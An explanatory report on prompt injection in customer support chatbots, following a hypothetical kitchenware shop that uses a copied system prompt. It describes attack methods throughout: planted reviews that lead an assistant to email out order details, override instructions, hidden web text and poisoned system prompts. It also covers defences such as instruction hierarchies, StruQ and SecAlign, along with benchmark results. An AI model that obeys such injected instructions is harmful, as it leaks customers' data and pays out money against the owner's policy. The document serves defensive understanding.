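# Prompt injection in customer support assistants and the risk from unreviewed outside prompts

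## What prompt injection is and how a support assistant is built

Prompt injection is a weakness of software built on large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The developer of such software writes instructions for the model in ordinary language. The software then adds other text to the model's input, such as a visitor's question, an email to summarise or a web page. Prompt injection happens when some of that other text contains instructions and the model follows them. The attacker only needs a way to get text into the model's input and does not have to break into a server or steal a password.

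*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) notes that customer service chatbots are widespread but little studied. It examines the ready-made plugins that let people who are not programmers add a chatbot to a website. A support assistant is a chatbot of this kind that answers a company's customers and may also act for them, for instance by tracking a parcel or booking an appointment. Its owner rarely writes its prompt from scratch, because many commercial plugins come with default prompts and anyone can find more on the web.

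### A shop with a copied prompt

A small, hypothetical British shop sells pans and casserole dishes online, and each part of its assistant is ordinary. The owner finds a customer service prompt in a public prompt library, a website where people post prompts for others to reuse. She likes the tone, puts in her shop's name and pastes the text into her chatbot software. She reads only the first of its two pages, and nobody at the shop knows who wrote it. It is an outside prompt, meaning a prompt written by someone other than the company that deploys it.

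The assistant reads the shop's product pages so that it can answer questions about sizes and materials, and those pages show customer reviews under each description. It also has three tools, functions that the model can ask the shop's software to run:

- The order tool looks up an order by its number.
- The refund tool pays back up to 50 pounds. The limit sits in the code, so the software rejects a larger sum whatever the model requests, but nothing in the code checks whether the customer is owed anything.
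- The email tool sends a message to any address, with any text, that the model supplies.

Kaya and colleagues found real website chatbots with tools for looking up orders. Some of the plugins they tested also let a site's owner connect tools that run code on the site's server.

### What happens to one message

A customer writes that her casserole dish arrived with a chipped lid, gives her order number and asks what the shop can do. Before the model answers, the software combines several texts by different authors into one input. Each text has a role, a label that identifies its source to the model. The roles are "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the customer's messages, "assistant" for the model's earlier replies and "tool" for function results.

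1. The software puts the system prompt first. These are the developer's standing instructions, which go to the model with every conversation: the assistant's name and manner, the returns policy, when to use which tool. The shop controls this text in the sense that the owner can change any word of it. But a stranger wrote it, and she has not read all of it.

2. Next comes the conversation history, since the model needs the earlier messages to make sense of the new one. The customer wrote half of them and the model generated the rest. Whether the shop controls the record depends on where it lives. Some of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined store it on a server. Others leave it in the visitor's browser, which sends it back with each message, and a visitor with a little skill can alter what her own browser sends. The owner of the kitchenware shop has never asked which sort hers is.

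3. The customer's new message follows, under the user role. She wrote it, and the shop has no control over it at all.

4. The software then searches a stored copy of the shop's pages for passages that match the question and adds them to the input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and the passages are the retrieved text. Here the likely matches are the casserole's product page and any review that mentions chips. The shop wrote the description and strangers wrote the reviews. The shop can delete a review or stop showing reviews, but it does not choose their words. Nor does the model necessarily receive any sign of where one author stops and the next begins: the page-collecting software that Kaya and colleagues tested mostly strips out a page's structure and keeps all the visible text.

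5. The model call comes next. The shop's software sends the whole input, along with a short description of each tool, to the company that runs the model. The shop picked that provider, and perhaps the particular model, but it had no part in the training that determines how the model treats what it receives.

6. The output may be a tool call instead of an answer. It then consists of a tool's name and the values to use, in this case the order tool and the customer's order number. The shop's software runs the function and returns the result under the tool role, and the model runs again. The model generated the request, and anything in its input may have shaped it, including a review. The result comes from the shop's own database, although a delivery note that the customer typed at checkout would still be her writing. On the next round the model may request a refund.

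7. At last the model generates a reply, and the software shows it to the customer and adds it to the history. Nobody at the shop reads it first. The customer will reasonably take it as the shop's word.

The shop's staff wrote only the product description in that input, and perhaps the tool descriptions and a few edits to the prompt. They could have read only some of the rest in advance, because the customer's message did not exist until she sent it.

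### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Direct injection is prompt injection by the person who is talking to the assistant. At the kitchenware shop, a customer with no claim to a refund might phrase his message as a new rule about refunds, and the model might call the refund tool. The shop would then lose up to 50 pounds, and the attacker has to take part in the conversation himself to get it.

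In indirect injection, the hostile text is in material that the assistant reads, and the user has done nothing wrong. Suppose someone posts a review of the casserole dish that contains instructions for the assistant. Weeks later, the customer with the chipped lid asks her question and the software retrieves the review. The model follows the instructions, looks up her order and emails the details to an address she has never seen. Kaya and colleagues stress that such an attack persists. Once the review is in the assistant's stored pages, it can take effect in any later conversation that retrieves it, with no further effort from the person who posted it.

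Injected text can reach an assistant by routes other than a review, and *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the idea of indirect injection, describes several. An attacker can plant text on a public page and wait for a search to fetch it, or email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. He can make the text invisible to people who view the page, or hide it in an image. He can also trick users into copying a snippet from his website and pasting it into a chatbot. This is close to what the shop's owner did, except that she pasted her snippet into the system prompt, where it has the most authority.

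Jailbreaking is a different attack, in which a user tries to get past the safeguards that a model's provider built into it, for example to obtain help with a weapon. Kaya and colleagues distinguish the two attacks by the parties involved. Jailbreaking involves a trusted provider and an untrusted user. Prompt injection adds a third party, the application's developer, who is also trusted, and the untrusted party is either the user or the source of some data.

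The distinction matters because an injected instruction can be harmless in itself. A support assistant should act on "Refund this order" several times a day, so no provider would train a model to refuse it. Whether the instruction is wrong depends on the shop's policy and on who is asking. A model that resists every jailbreak could therefore still issue refunds because of an instruction in a review. A single message can also attempt both attacks, which is one reason people confuse the terms.

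Writers have used the term "prompt injection" in different ways from early on. Greshake and colleagues counted getting around content restrictions as prompt injection. By March 2024 the software developer Simon Willison (2024) was complaining that people kept using the term when they meant jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, by the blogger Maxime, records his test, which is that prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted input to a trusted prompt from the developer. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common security risks, defines the term more broadly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP counts any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, whether or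 not the person behind it meant harm.

Willison's test is the more useful of the two for the kitchenware shop because it directs attention to the points in the seven steps where the software joins text from different authors. But both the test and the count of three parties assume that the developer's text deserves trust, and that assumption fits the shop badly. When the owner pastes in a prompt that she has not read to the end, a fourth party has written the text that the model is meant to give the most weight.

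### From a private report to the top of a risk list

The weakness came to light in 2022 in GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI then offered to developers. According to *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), by the young AI safety company Preamble, the company found it in tasks where GPT-3 had to sort text into categories. Preamble emailed OpenAI about it on 3 May, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble kept the report private until 22 September. A day later, its co-founder Jonathan Cefalu claimed the discovery as his own in a comment on *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier.

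By then the problem was public, because on 11 September Riley Goodside had posted examples in which he asked GPT-3 to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an order to ignore the request and print something else, and GPT-3 obeyed it. Goodside then added a warning to his instructions that the passage might contain tricks and that the model must not follow them. GPT-3 still obeyed the order in the passage. This was an early hint that telling a model to be careful may not be enough, though it came from a handful of tries on one model.

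The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He took it from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. A Twitter user had used the same phrase in May, but Willison came to it independently. He was more concerned with products than with the model. Developers were already selling software that added a customer's text to a prewritten prompt, and Willison showed that the customer could make such software ignore the prompt or print it out. Within days, strangers did both to a recruitment company's Twitter bot.

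All of this was direct injection. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks in which the attacker never talks to the model. They targeted Bing's chat, which ran on GPT-4, and test applications of their own. Instructions on a web page, hidden from the user viewing it, affected the Bing assistant when it read the same page. An assistant that reads reviews for a user is exposed in much the same way.

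Prompt injection ranks first in OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The current edition, published in August (OWASP, 2026), is the third in a row to put it at the top. The security vendor Invicti reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that a vote among practitioners accounts for three quarters of the ranking's weight. The rest comes from a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if the ranking had used the incidents alone.

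OWASP says fewer successful attacks reach the public databases because teams work hard to prevent injection. That may be right, but the numbers would also be low if attackers seldom bothered to exploit the weakness or if victims did not notice. A shop that loses 50 pounds to a planted review is also unlikely to file a report in a vulnerability database. The first-place ranking is best read as the judgement of people who defend these systems, not as a measurement of how often the attack succeeds.

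Two other entries are relevant to the kitchenware shop. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026) lists excessive agency third and supply chain risks fourth. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, wider permissions or more freedom to act than its job requires, and an email tool that can send to any address is a fair example. Supply chain risks come from components that a company takes from outside, and it seems reasonable to count a system prompt from a public library as one.

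A review is plainly not an instruction, and any new member of staff would know that without being told. The owner would also say that she gave the assistant clear instructions. Why, then, does a model that receives both texts sometimes follow the review instead, and how does a system prompt copied from outside make that more likely?

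## Why language models confuse instructions with data

The confusion starts with how text reaches the model. The shop's software keeps the system prompt, the customer's message and the review of the casserole dish as separate records, but the model receives them as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers.

### One sequence with markers in it

Before each call, software joins the messages into one sequence and puts a special token at the start of each to show its type, such as system or user. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) explains that these tokens let a model tell one type of message from another. For the customer with the chipped lid, the sequence starts with the system token and two pages of copied prompt, followed by a user token, her complaint, and the passages that the search fetched, including the review.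 From the whole sequence, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again until the reply is complete.

Software can guarantee where the markers go. It can also prevent customer text from becoming special tokens, though a later section describes programs that neglect this. But it can't guarantee what the model does with a marker. When a clerk without permission tries to open the payroll file, the operating system checks a list and refuses every time. No step in a language model's calculation checks who wrote a sentence. The system marker is a number that goes into the same arithmetic as the customer's words, and its effect on the reply depends on how the provider trained the model.

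*When Context Gets Root* (August 2026) describes two reasons models tend to follow instructions from higher roles. Providers deliberately train models to put those instructions first and to reject conflicting ones from lower roles. Ordinary training conversations reinforce this behavior, because the assistant in recorded chats nearly always does what the system prompt asks. The model learns this pattern along with the rules of grammar, but even a strong pattern can fail on text unlike the training examples.

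Models do not all treat the markers alike, as they would if software enforced them. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports an experiment that gave eight models a system message and a user message that contradicted each other on format, vocabulary or style, so that a program could check which one each model followed. Some models favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and for others the choice of channel made no difference. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, usually followed the user, but its internal state already showed which instruction it would follow. Adjusting that state to favour the system message raised genuine compliance with it from 13 to 53 per cent. This test covered only one model and four conflicts, and conflicts over formatting are very different from conflicts over refunds. Still, the boundary between the channels is a matter of degree, since researchers can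 strengthen it by adjusting a few internal values.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) proposes how a model comes to mistake one author for another. In training data, the role marker always matches the writing style. Text marked as the user's looks like questions, and text marked as the model's own reasoning looks like analysis. A model can therefore learn to recognise a role from style alone and still get every training example right.

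To separate the effect of role markers from the effect of wording, the researchers wrapped identical copies of ordinary web text in each of five role markers. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal values as input, to identify the marker. Because the words were the same in every copy, the probe could only detect the effect of the marker. Using the probe, they found that the model represented injected text as the role that the text imitated. If so, the model may represent a review written in the tone of a note from the shop's management as something close to an actual note from management.

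### The attack written as a formula

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, gave prompt injection a formal definition. They call the job that the application is meant to do the target task. It consists of an instruction, sᵗ, and some data, xᵗ. The application joins the two and passes the result to the model f, so its normal output is

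f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ)

where ⊕ means writing one string after another. The attacker has a task of his own, the injected task, with an instruction sᵉ and data xᵉ. He cannot touch sᵗ, but he can alter the data. If A stands for his method of doing so, the altered data are

x̃ = A(xᵗ, sᵉ, xᵉ)

and the model receives sᵗ ⊕ x̃. A prompt injection attack is a change to the data that makes the application accomplish the injected task instead of the target task.

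At the kitchenware shop, sᵗ is the system prompt together with the customer's question about her lid, and the data xᵗ are the product page and its honest reviews. The injected instruction sᵉ is to send out the details of an order, and xᵉ is the address to send them to. The altered data x̃ are the same product page with one more review at the bottom. The attack succeeds if f(sᵗ ⊕ x̃) is a call to the email tool with that address. The notation shows the weakness, since f takes a single argument and ⊕ does not mark where sᵗ ends.

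The definition does not specify the method A, and Liu and colleagues tested five versions of it. The first adds the injected task to the end of the data. The second inserts line breaks or similar characters before the injected task, and the third tells the model to disregard what came before. The fourth inserts a false answer to the target task, so that the injected task looks like the start of a new one. The fifth combines these methods.

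The tests used seven routine language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, each as both the target task and the injected task. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the model performs the injected task. Against GPT-4, the simple version averaged 0.62 and the false answer 0.70, and the combined version scored higher than either. The researchers put the instruction in the system message and the data in the user message, so role markers separated the two throughout. Across ten models, larger ones tended to be easier to attack, possibly because a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following the attacker's.

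Those models date from 2023, and current ones do far better. The definition is less dated, though it suits some applications more than others. A spam filter's instruction is clearly separate from the messages it sorts, but a support assistant has no such separation because the customer's message is both data to examine and a request the assistant is supposed to carry out.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

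Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack that can be prevented completely. The shop's order tool looks up orders in a database using SQL, the language programs use to query most databases. A careless programmer would write the command as text and paste in whatever order number the customer gave. The database's parser reads the finished text and works out which parts are commands and which are values. If the customer's "order number" contains a quotation mark in the right place, the parser ends the value there and treats the rest as a further command. The customer could then read other people's orders.

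A prepared statement, also called a parameterised query, prevents this by splitting the work:

1. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the value will go, for example `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_number = ?`.
2. The database parses the command. From this point its structure is fixed as one search in one table with one comparison.
3. The program sends the order number separately, and the database compares it with the numbers on file.

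Parsing is finished by step 3, so the database treats an order number full of SQL commands as a value that matches no order, however cleverly the attacker wrote it.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces the same pattern back to payphones. Early phones signaled to the exchange that a caller had hung up by sending a 2600 hertz tone down the line that carried the voices. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced the same tone, so people could blow it into the handset to make free calls. Phone companies solved the problem by moving the signals to a separate channel.

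A language model has no equivalent of step 2. The owner's software may store the prompt as a template with a slot for the customer's message, but nothing interprets the template before the message arrives. The model processes the instructions and the message together on every call, and the customer's tokens contribute to the calculation of the reply just as the owner's do. The model also can't treat the message as an inert value, because it has to interpret the words to answer them. A prepared statement inside the shop's order tool can therefore prevent SQL injection there, but an injected review can still cause the model to request the wrong customer's order. The database would return that order because the query is well formed.

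In December 2025, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre warned that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection misleads people. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by its technical director for platforms research, David C, argues that developers who know the SQL problem will expect a similar fix. A database carries out instructions and stores data, but inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Detecting attacks, marking data as data and training models to prefer instructions all try to impose this distinction on a technology that lacks it. He concludes that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection the way they can rule out SQL injection.

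David C would rather treat the model as a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that an outsider without them tricks into acting for him. The shop's assistant is one because it can send email and pay out money, and the reviewer can't. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy by making it check whom it is acting for. David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", so he advises developers to limit the harm it can do. They should assess each tool as if they were handing it straight to the attacker. For the kitchenware shop, that means imagining that every reviewer has a button that pays out up to 50 pounds and another that emails any text to anyone.

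David C bases this argument on how models work and gives no measurement of how often they fail. Such failures might be very rare even if no one can rule them out, and two lines of research have tried to make them rare through training.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank user messages and user messages outrank the output of tools. A model that followed it would obey lower-level instructions that fit with the higher ones and disregard those that conflict. If the system message sets up a chatbot to sell cars, the model would agree to a user's request to speak Spanish but disregard a demand to sell a car for one dollar.

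The researchers needed training examples of both cases and had models write most of them. For instructions that fit, they used a method called context synthesis. They split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different levels. The system message might contain the request for a poem, and the user message the request for Spanish. The model had to produce the answer it would have given if the whole request had been in the system message.

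For conflicting instructions, they did the reverse, which they called context ignorance. The model had to answer as if it had never received the lower-priority instruction, or refuse if no sensible answer was possible. For web searches, they trained another model to insert instructions into the results and rewarded it when these confused the target model. The target then learned to give the answer it would have given to the original results.

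The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a copy that had not received them. Robustness improved in every main test, with the largest gain, 63 per cent, against attempts to extract the system message. It also improved by up to 34 per cent against attacks that they had deliberately left out of training, such as injections through tools other than web browsing. The trained model also did much better than a model whose system message spelled out the order of priority. This fits Riley Goodside's experience in 2022, when warning GPT-3 about tricks had no effect.

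The training made the new model refuse or ignore some harmless requests that resembled attacks, although the model handled most ordinary instructions almost as well as before. Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

OpenAI used the instruction hierarchy method in GPT-4o mini, and other researchers have since extended it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a hierarchy with five levels and penalizes severe violations more during training. For example, letting a tool output override the platform's safety rules counts as a worse error than a minor violation at a lower level.

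### Training a separate channel for data

StruQ stays closer to the prepared statement. Chen and colleagues propose an interface that takes the prompt and the data as two separate inputs instead of a single string. Their system's front end, which is ordinary software, joins the two with separators built from reserved tokens and deletes anything in the data that resembles a separator. A customer therefore cannot imitate the boundary, and this part of the defense is guaranteed because program code enforces it.

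The other half is training. The researchers took a standard set of examples that teach a model to follow instructions and added copies with an extra instruction in the data. The model learned to follow the prompt and to ignore the extra instruction. In formal terms, training minimises

−log p(y_w | x)

where x is the input with the injection and y_w is the right answer, the one that responds to the prompt. The quantity falls as the model assigns the right answer a higher probability.

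StruQ reduced the success rate of every handwritten attack tested to below 2 per cent. It was less effective against programs that automatically search for effective wording. One such program, which uses the model's internal gradients to choose its words, succeeded 97 per cent of the time against an undefended Llama model and 58 per cent of the time against StruQ. The separators between instructions and data were intact in those tests, but the model still followed instructions in the data, which a database using a prepared statement cannot do.

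*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the problem to the training formula. A program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs has only two possible outputs, so raising the probability of "cat" lowers that of "dog". A language model can produce countless answers, so raising the probability of the right one does little to suppress the one the attacker wants. SecAlign therefore trains the model on sets of three: an input with an injection, the answer to the real instruction, and the answer to the injected one. The training makes the first answer more likely than the second. Nobody has to judge the examples by hand, because it is always clear which instruction is real.

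Although SecAlign's training included only two simple kinds of attack, none of the handwritten attacks in the tests succeeded. Most automatically optimised attacks succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time, and the strongest reached 8 per cent on Llama3-8B-Instruct. The model remained about as useful as it was before the training.

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) later argued in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that earlier studies of such defences tested too narrow a range of attacks and paid too little attention to whether the defended models stayed generally useful. In broader tests, existing defences performed worse than originally reported. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) presents attacks that use knowledge of a model's internal design to break defences based on this kind of training.

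### How well current models keep instructions and data apart

*IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested 32 model configurations on conflicts at two of the boundaries in the hierarchy. When a user's request conflicted with the system message, the models followed the system message about 86 per cent of the time if the user openly challenged the rule, and 83 per cent if the request looked like an ordinary task. A customer who politely asks a shop's assistant for something the policy forbids may therefore get slightly further than one who announces a new policy.

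The boundary between the user and the tools was weaker. When text in a tool's output conflicted with the user's task, compliance with the user fell to 68 to 72 per cent. The models fully adopted the injected instruction in 32 per cent of runs that tested injection directly, but avoided any violation in 95 per cent of runs about disparaging a brand. A language model judged the runs, so the exact percentages depend on its verdicts. But the pattern matches OpenAI's own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 seldom failed when the attack came through the chat and failed more often when it came through tools and outside content.

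Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the documents on capabilities and safety that accompany new models. Many cards use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety. The benchmark places hostile instructions in material processed by an agent, a model that carries out a task with tools. The usual figure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, scored 2.0 per cent on that measure and 0.2 per cent for a single attempt, according to the system card quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

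OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 8.5 per cent for the company's newest model at the time, with safeguards on, across 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. Gray Swan has since started a public tracker. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

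Share of scenarios in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeded:

| Model | Results published with Claude Opus 5 | Results published with GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | | |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | | | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | | | 64.7% |
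| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | | | 94.3% |

Scores in different columns are not directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol has different scores in two of them, so the attacks or the settings must have differed. A gap of a few points between models in different columns is therefore meaningless, though a gap between 2 and 94 per cent is not. The owner of a small shop may never have checked which model her chatbot plugin uses, and that setting could matter more than anything she writes in the prompt.

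OpenAI's internal results look better than the Gray Swan figure. Astra withstood 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks, up from 96.23 per cent for its predecessor, and 99.99 per cent of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions. An automated attacker named GPT-Red generated those tests. OpenAI also trained Astra against attacks from such a system, so the scores may partly reflect familiarity with that attacker's style.

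The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate of a single attempt, because an attacker can keep trying a public support assistant unless the software stops him. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for a model from November 2025 of 4.7 per cent for one strong attack, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 per cent chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99 per cent of the time. The measured figure is lower, which suggests that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The average would therefore understate the risk to a shop in one of the weaker scenarios.

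Results also vary with the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the attack success rate was 17.8 per cent for one attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th, or 57.1 per cent by the 200th with extra safeguards. For Opus 4.8 in coding without safeguards, VentureBeat reported a 7.03 per cent success rate for a single attempt by an attacker who adapted to the model. The same model's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark was 0.5 per cent. The settings differ, but a fixed collection of attacks probably understates the risk from a determined person who devises new ones.

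None of these tests covers a shop's chat assistant with access to a refund tool. They do show that an application's exposure depends on what the model can do and what it reads, so the kitchenware shop can learn little from a coding agent's good score.

### Can better training close the gap?

The case for training rests on how quickly models have improved. On the same test, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 27.0 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 per cent against GPT-6 Astra, which appeared in the same year. OpenAI credits a cycle in which one model is trained to attack and the next is trained to resist those attacks. By July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) described the commonly used robustness tests as too easy for the company's latest models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios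 when the model ran in Anthropic's own software.

Progress also depends on how varied the training attacks are. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They used two automated tools to collect successful attacks on a small model, then retrained the model separately on each collection. One tool had found 7,132 attacks and the other 4,282, but the model trained on the larger collection was weaker. At worst, new attacks hijacked 19 of its 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other model. The researchers think the larger collection contained many rewordings of the same few tricks.

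The team tested only forty tasks, chosen because they were easy to break, but the pattern held in three of the four set-ups they tried. It weakens any vendor claim based on a count of attacks. The team then rewarded the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trained the model to check, before each action, whether the action served the user's request. After that, standard attacks on a public test bed succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still broke up to 10 per cent of the weak spots.

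People who read such figures differently often disagree about what closing the gap would mean. David C means the guarantee that a prepared statement gives, which no attack success rate above zero provides. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A developer of support software may accept a rate low enough that the expected loss is smaller than the cost of staff. That is reasonable for a refund tool with a ceiling of 50 pounds, but much less so for an email tool that can send a customer's address to a stranger.

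Following instructions found in text is what makes the assistant useful. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a model could be safe from injection if it never followed instructions in lower-level messages, but that this would greatly damage its ability to follow instructions at all. The harm from ignoring instructions depends on the kind of text. A review of a casserole dish never needs to give the assistant an order, so a model that ignored every instruction in reviews would lose almost nothing. But the shop's returns page might include an instruction to offer a replacement lid before a refund, and the owner would want the assistant to follow it. Wallace and colleagues trained their model to disregard all instructions in search results and tool outputs, and they listed that as something to refine.

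*IH-Benchmark* found that models hold up better against users than against tool output. If usefulness were the main obstacle, the reverse should be true, because models must follow most of what users ask. The comparison is rough, since the conflicts at the two boundaries may not have been equally difficult. But it gives some reason to think that many of the remaining failures with reviews and web pages result from inadequate training, and that better training could reduce them further.

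The customer's own message is a different problem because it may be false. An honest customer and a dishonest one may send the same message in the same role, saying that the lid arrived chipped and asking for a refund that the shop's policy allows. Training can teach a model to disregard a customer who tries to rewrite the policy, but it cannot establish whether the lid was chipped. Checking that the action serves the user's request would not help either, since the user asked for the refund. To verify the claim, someone has to look at a photograph or the code has to check the order.

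None of this training protects the shop from the system prompt it copied. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot change the application's instruction, and StruQ, SecAlign and the instruction hierarchy rest on the same assumption. Once software places text under the system marker, the training that *When Context Gets Root* describes gives that text more influence, whoever wrote it. If the unread second page contains a hostile line, a model with a well-trained hierarchy will follow it more reliably than a model without one, and will put it above the customer's objections, unless the line asks for something that the provider's own safeguards forbid.

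## How outside prompts enter a support assistant and what they can carry

The owner of the kitchenware shop found her prompt in a public prompt library, but a stranger's text can reach a system prompt in other ways, sometimes without anyone looking for it.

A plugin's default prompt is the easiest outside prompt to overlook. Many commercial chatbot plugins come with one, as Kaya and colleagues noted, so the assistant may run on the plugin developer's text as soon as the owner switches it on. The owner has at least chosen that company, which has a name and a support address, whereas a prompt in a public library may be anonymous and come with no contact details. *PARASITE* (Pham and Le, 2025) describes a supply chain in which people download polished system prompts from marketplaces such as FlowGPT instead of writing their own. A marketplace may filter uploads automatically, but a fluent prompt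 with a hostile purpose can pass the filters.

Developers pick up prompts from blog posts and code repositories in much the same way, usually along with the code around them. A tutorial on building a support assistant may include a twenty-line sample prompt, and a reader who wants a working demonstration copies all of it. If the demonstration works, the sample prompt may go into production with it.

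If the shop pays a web agency to build its assistant, the agency may reuse the prompt from its last client's project, which one of its staff may have copied from a prompt library. The shop owner has a contract with the agency, but possibly neither of them knows who wrote the prompt.

Agent skills are the newest route. A skill is a folder containing a file of plain-language instructions, and often some scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025. When Liu, Chen and colleagues collected skills for *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) in January 2026, two community registries listed 98,380 of them, and neither vetted its listings. Most of these skills serve coding agents, so a shop's assistant is unlikely to load one itself. But the assistant's developer may use a coding agent, and a skill loaded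 by that agent can affect the prompt and code it writes for the assistant.

On all of these routes, someone adopts the text willingly. Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, call this passive access, because the attacker prepares a prompt and waits. They call it active access when the attacker breaks into the application, exploits a flaw in a library it uses, or intercepts its traffic, and then alters an originally harmless prompt.

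### Why software review misses a prompt

Software teams have routine checks that catch bad components. A colleague reads each code change before it goes live. A dependency list records the outside packages a program uses and their versions, and a scanner compares the list with databases of known flaws. Outside prompts tend to get past all of these checks.

A prompt looks like content to a reviewer because it is ordinary English about tone and returns, much like the shop's help page, and the person who edits it may not be a programmer. Scanners have trouble with prompts because they mostly search for suspicious code. Liu, Chen and colleagues sorted 632 flaws in malicious skills by location and found 84.2 per cent in the plain-language instruction file and only 8.5 per cent in scripts. They could search the scripts for fixed patterns, but hostile instructions varied so much in wording that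 they also had GPT-5.2 read the instruction files.

A pasted prompt is often missing from the dependency list as well, since it has no package name, version or registered publisher. This matters most when a prompt turns out to be bad. After Liu, Chen and colleagues reported 157 malicious skills, the registries removed all of them. Removal stops new downloads, but nobody can warn a shop that pasted a prompt into its settings six months earlier, because nobody else knows the copy exists.

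Some programs fetch the prompt by name from an online hub when they run, instead of using a pasted copy. This lets a developer improve the wording without releasing a new version of the software. If the request does not specify a fixed version, the hub returns whatever text the publisher has stored at that moment. The publisher can post a harmless prompt, wait until a few companies have approved it and then edit it, as can anyone who takes over the account. Those companies would then be using text they had not reviewed. The kitchenware shop's pasted copy is safer in this one respect, because it doesn't change when the publisher edits the original.

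### Four kinds of harm

An outside prompt can harm the company that adopts it in four ways, and only some of them require a hostile author.

- Hostile instructions: someone has deliberately written orders into the prompt that serve him and not the shop. Security researchers call this a poisoned prompt.
- Unsafe slots: a prompt template, which is a reusable prompt with gaps for software to fill, may insert the customer's message at a point where the model treats it as the developer's own words. The next section explains how.
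- Missing limits: the prompt may not restrict the assistant to certain tasks or give conditions for using a tool. Suppose that the author of the shop's prompt had no refund tool and wrote that the assistant should do everything it can to leave a customer happy. That was sensible advice on his website. On hers, it is an invitation to pay out 50 pounds to anyone who complains.
- Executable settings: some hubs store a prompt together with settings that software acts on directly, such as the address of the server that runs the model. These can do damage even if the wording is harmless.

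Hostile instructions and executable settings are mainly the work of an attacker, and researchers have documented both.

### Hostile instructions in the system prompt

Guo and Cai's study is an early attempt to define and test system prompt poisoning. They write sᵗ for the original system prompt, sᵖ for the poisoned one and f for the model's response. An attack is system prompt poisoning if

∃ sᵖ, X such that f(sᵖ, xᵢ) ≠ f(sᵗ, xᵢ) for every xᵢ in X

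where X is a set of user messages. This reverses the definition by Liu, Jia and colleagues: the attacker changes the instruction, and the customer's messages stay exactly as she wrote them.

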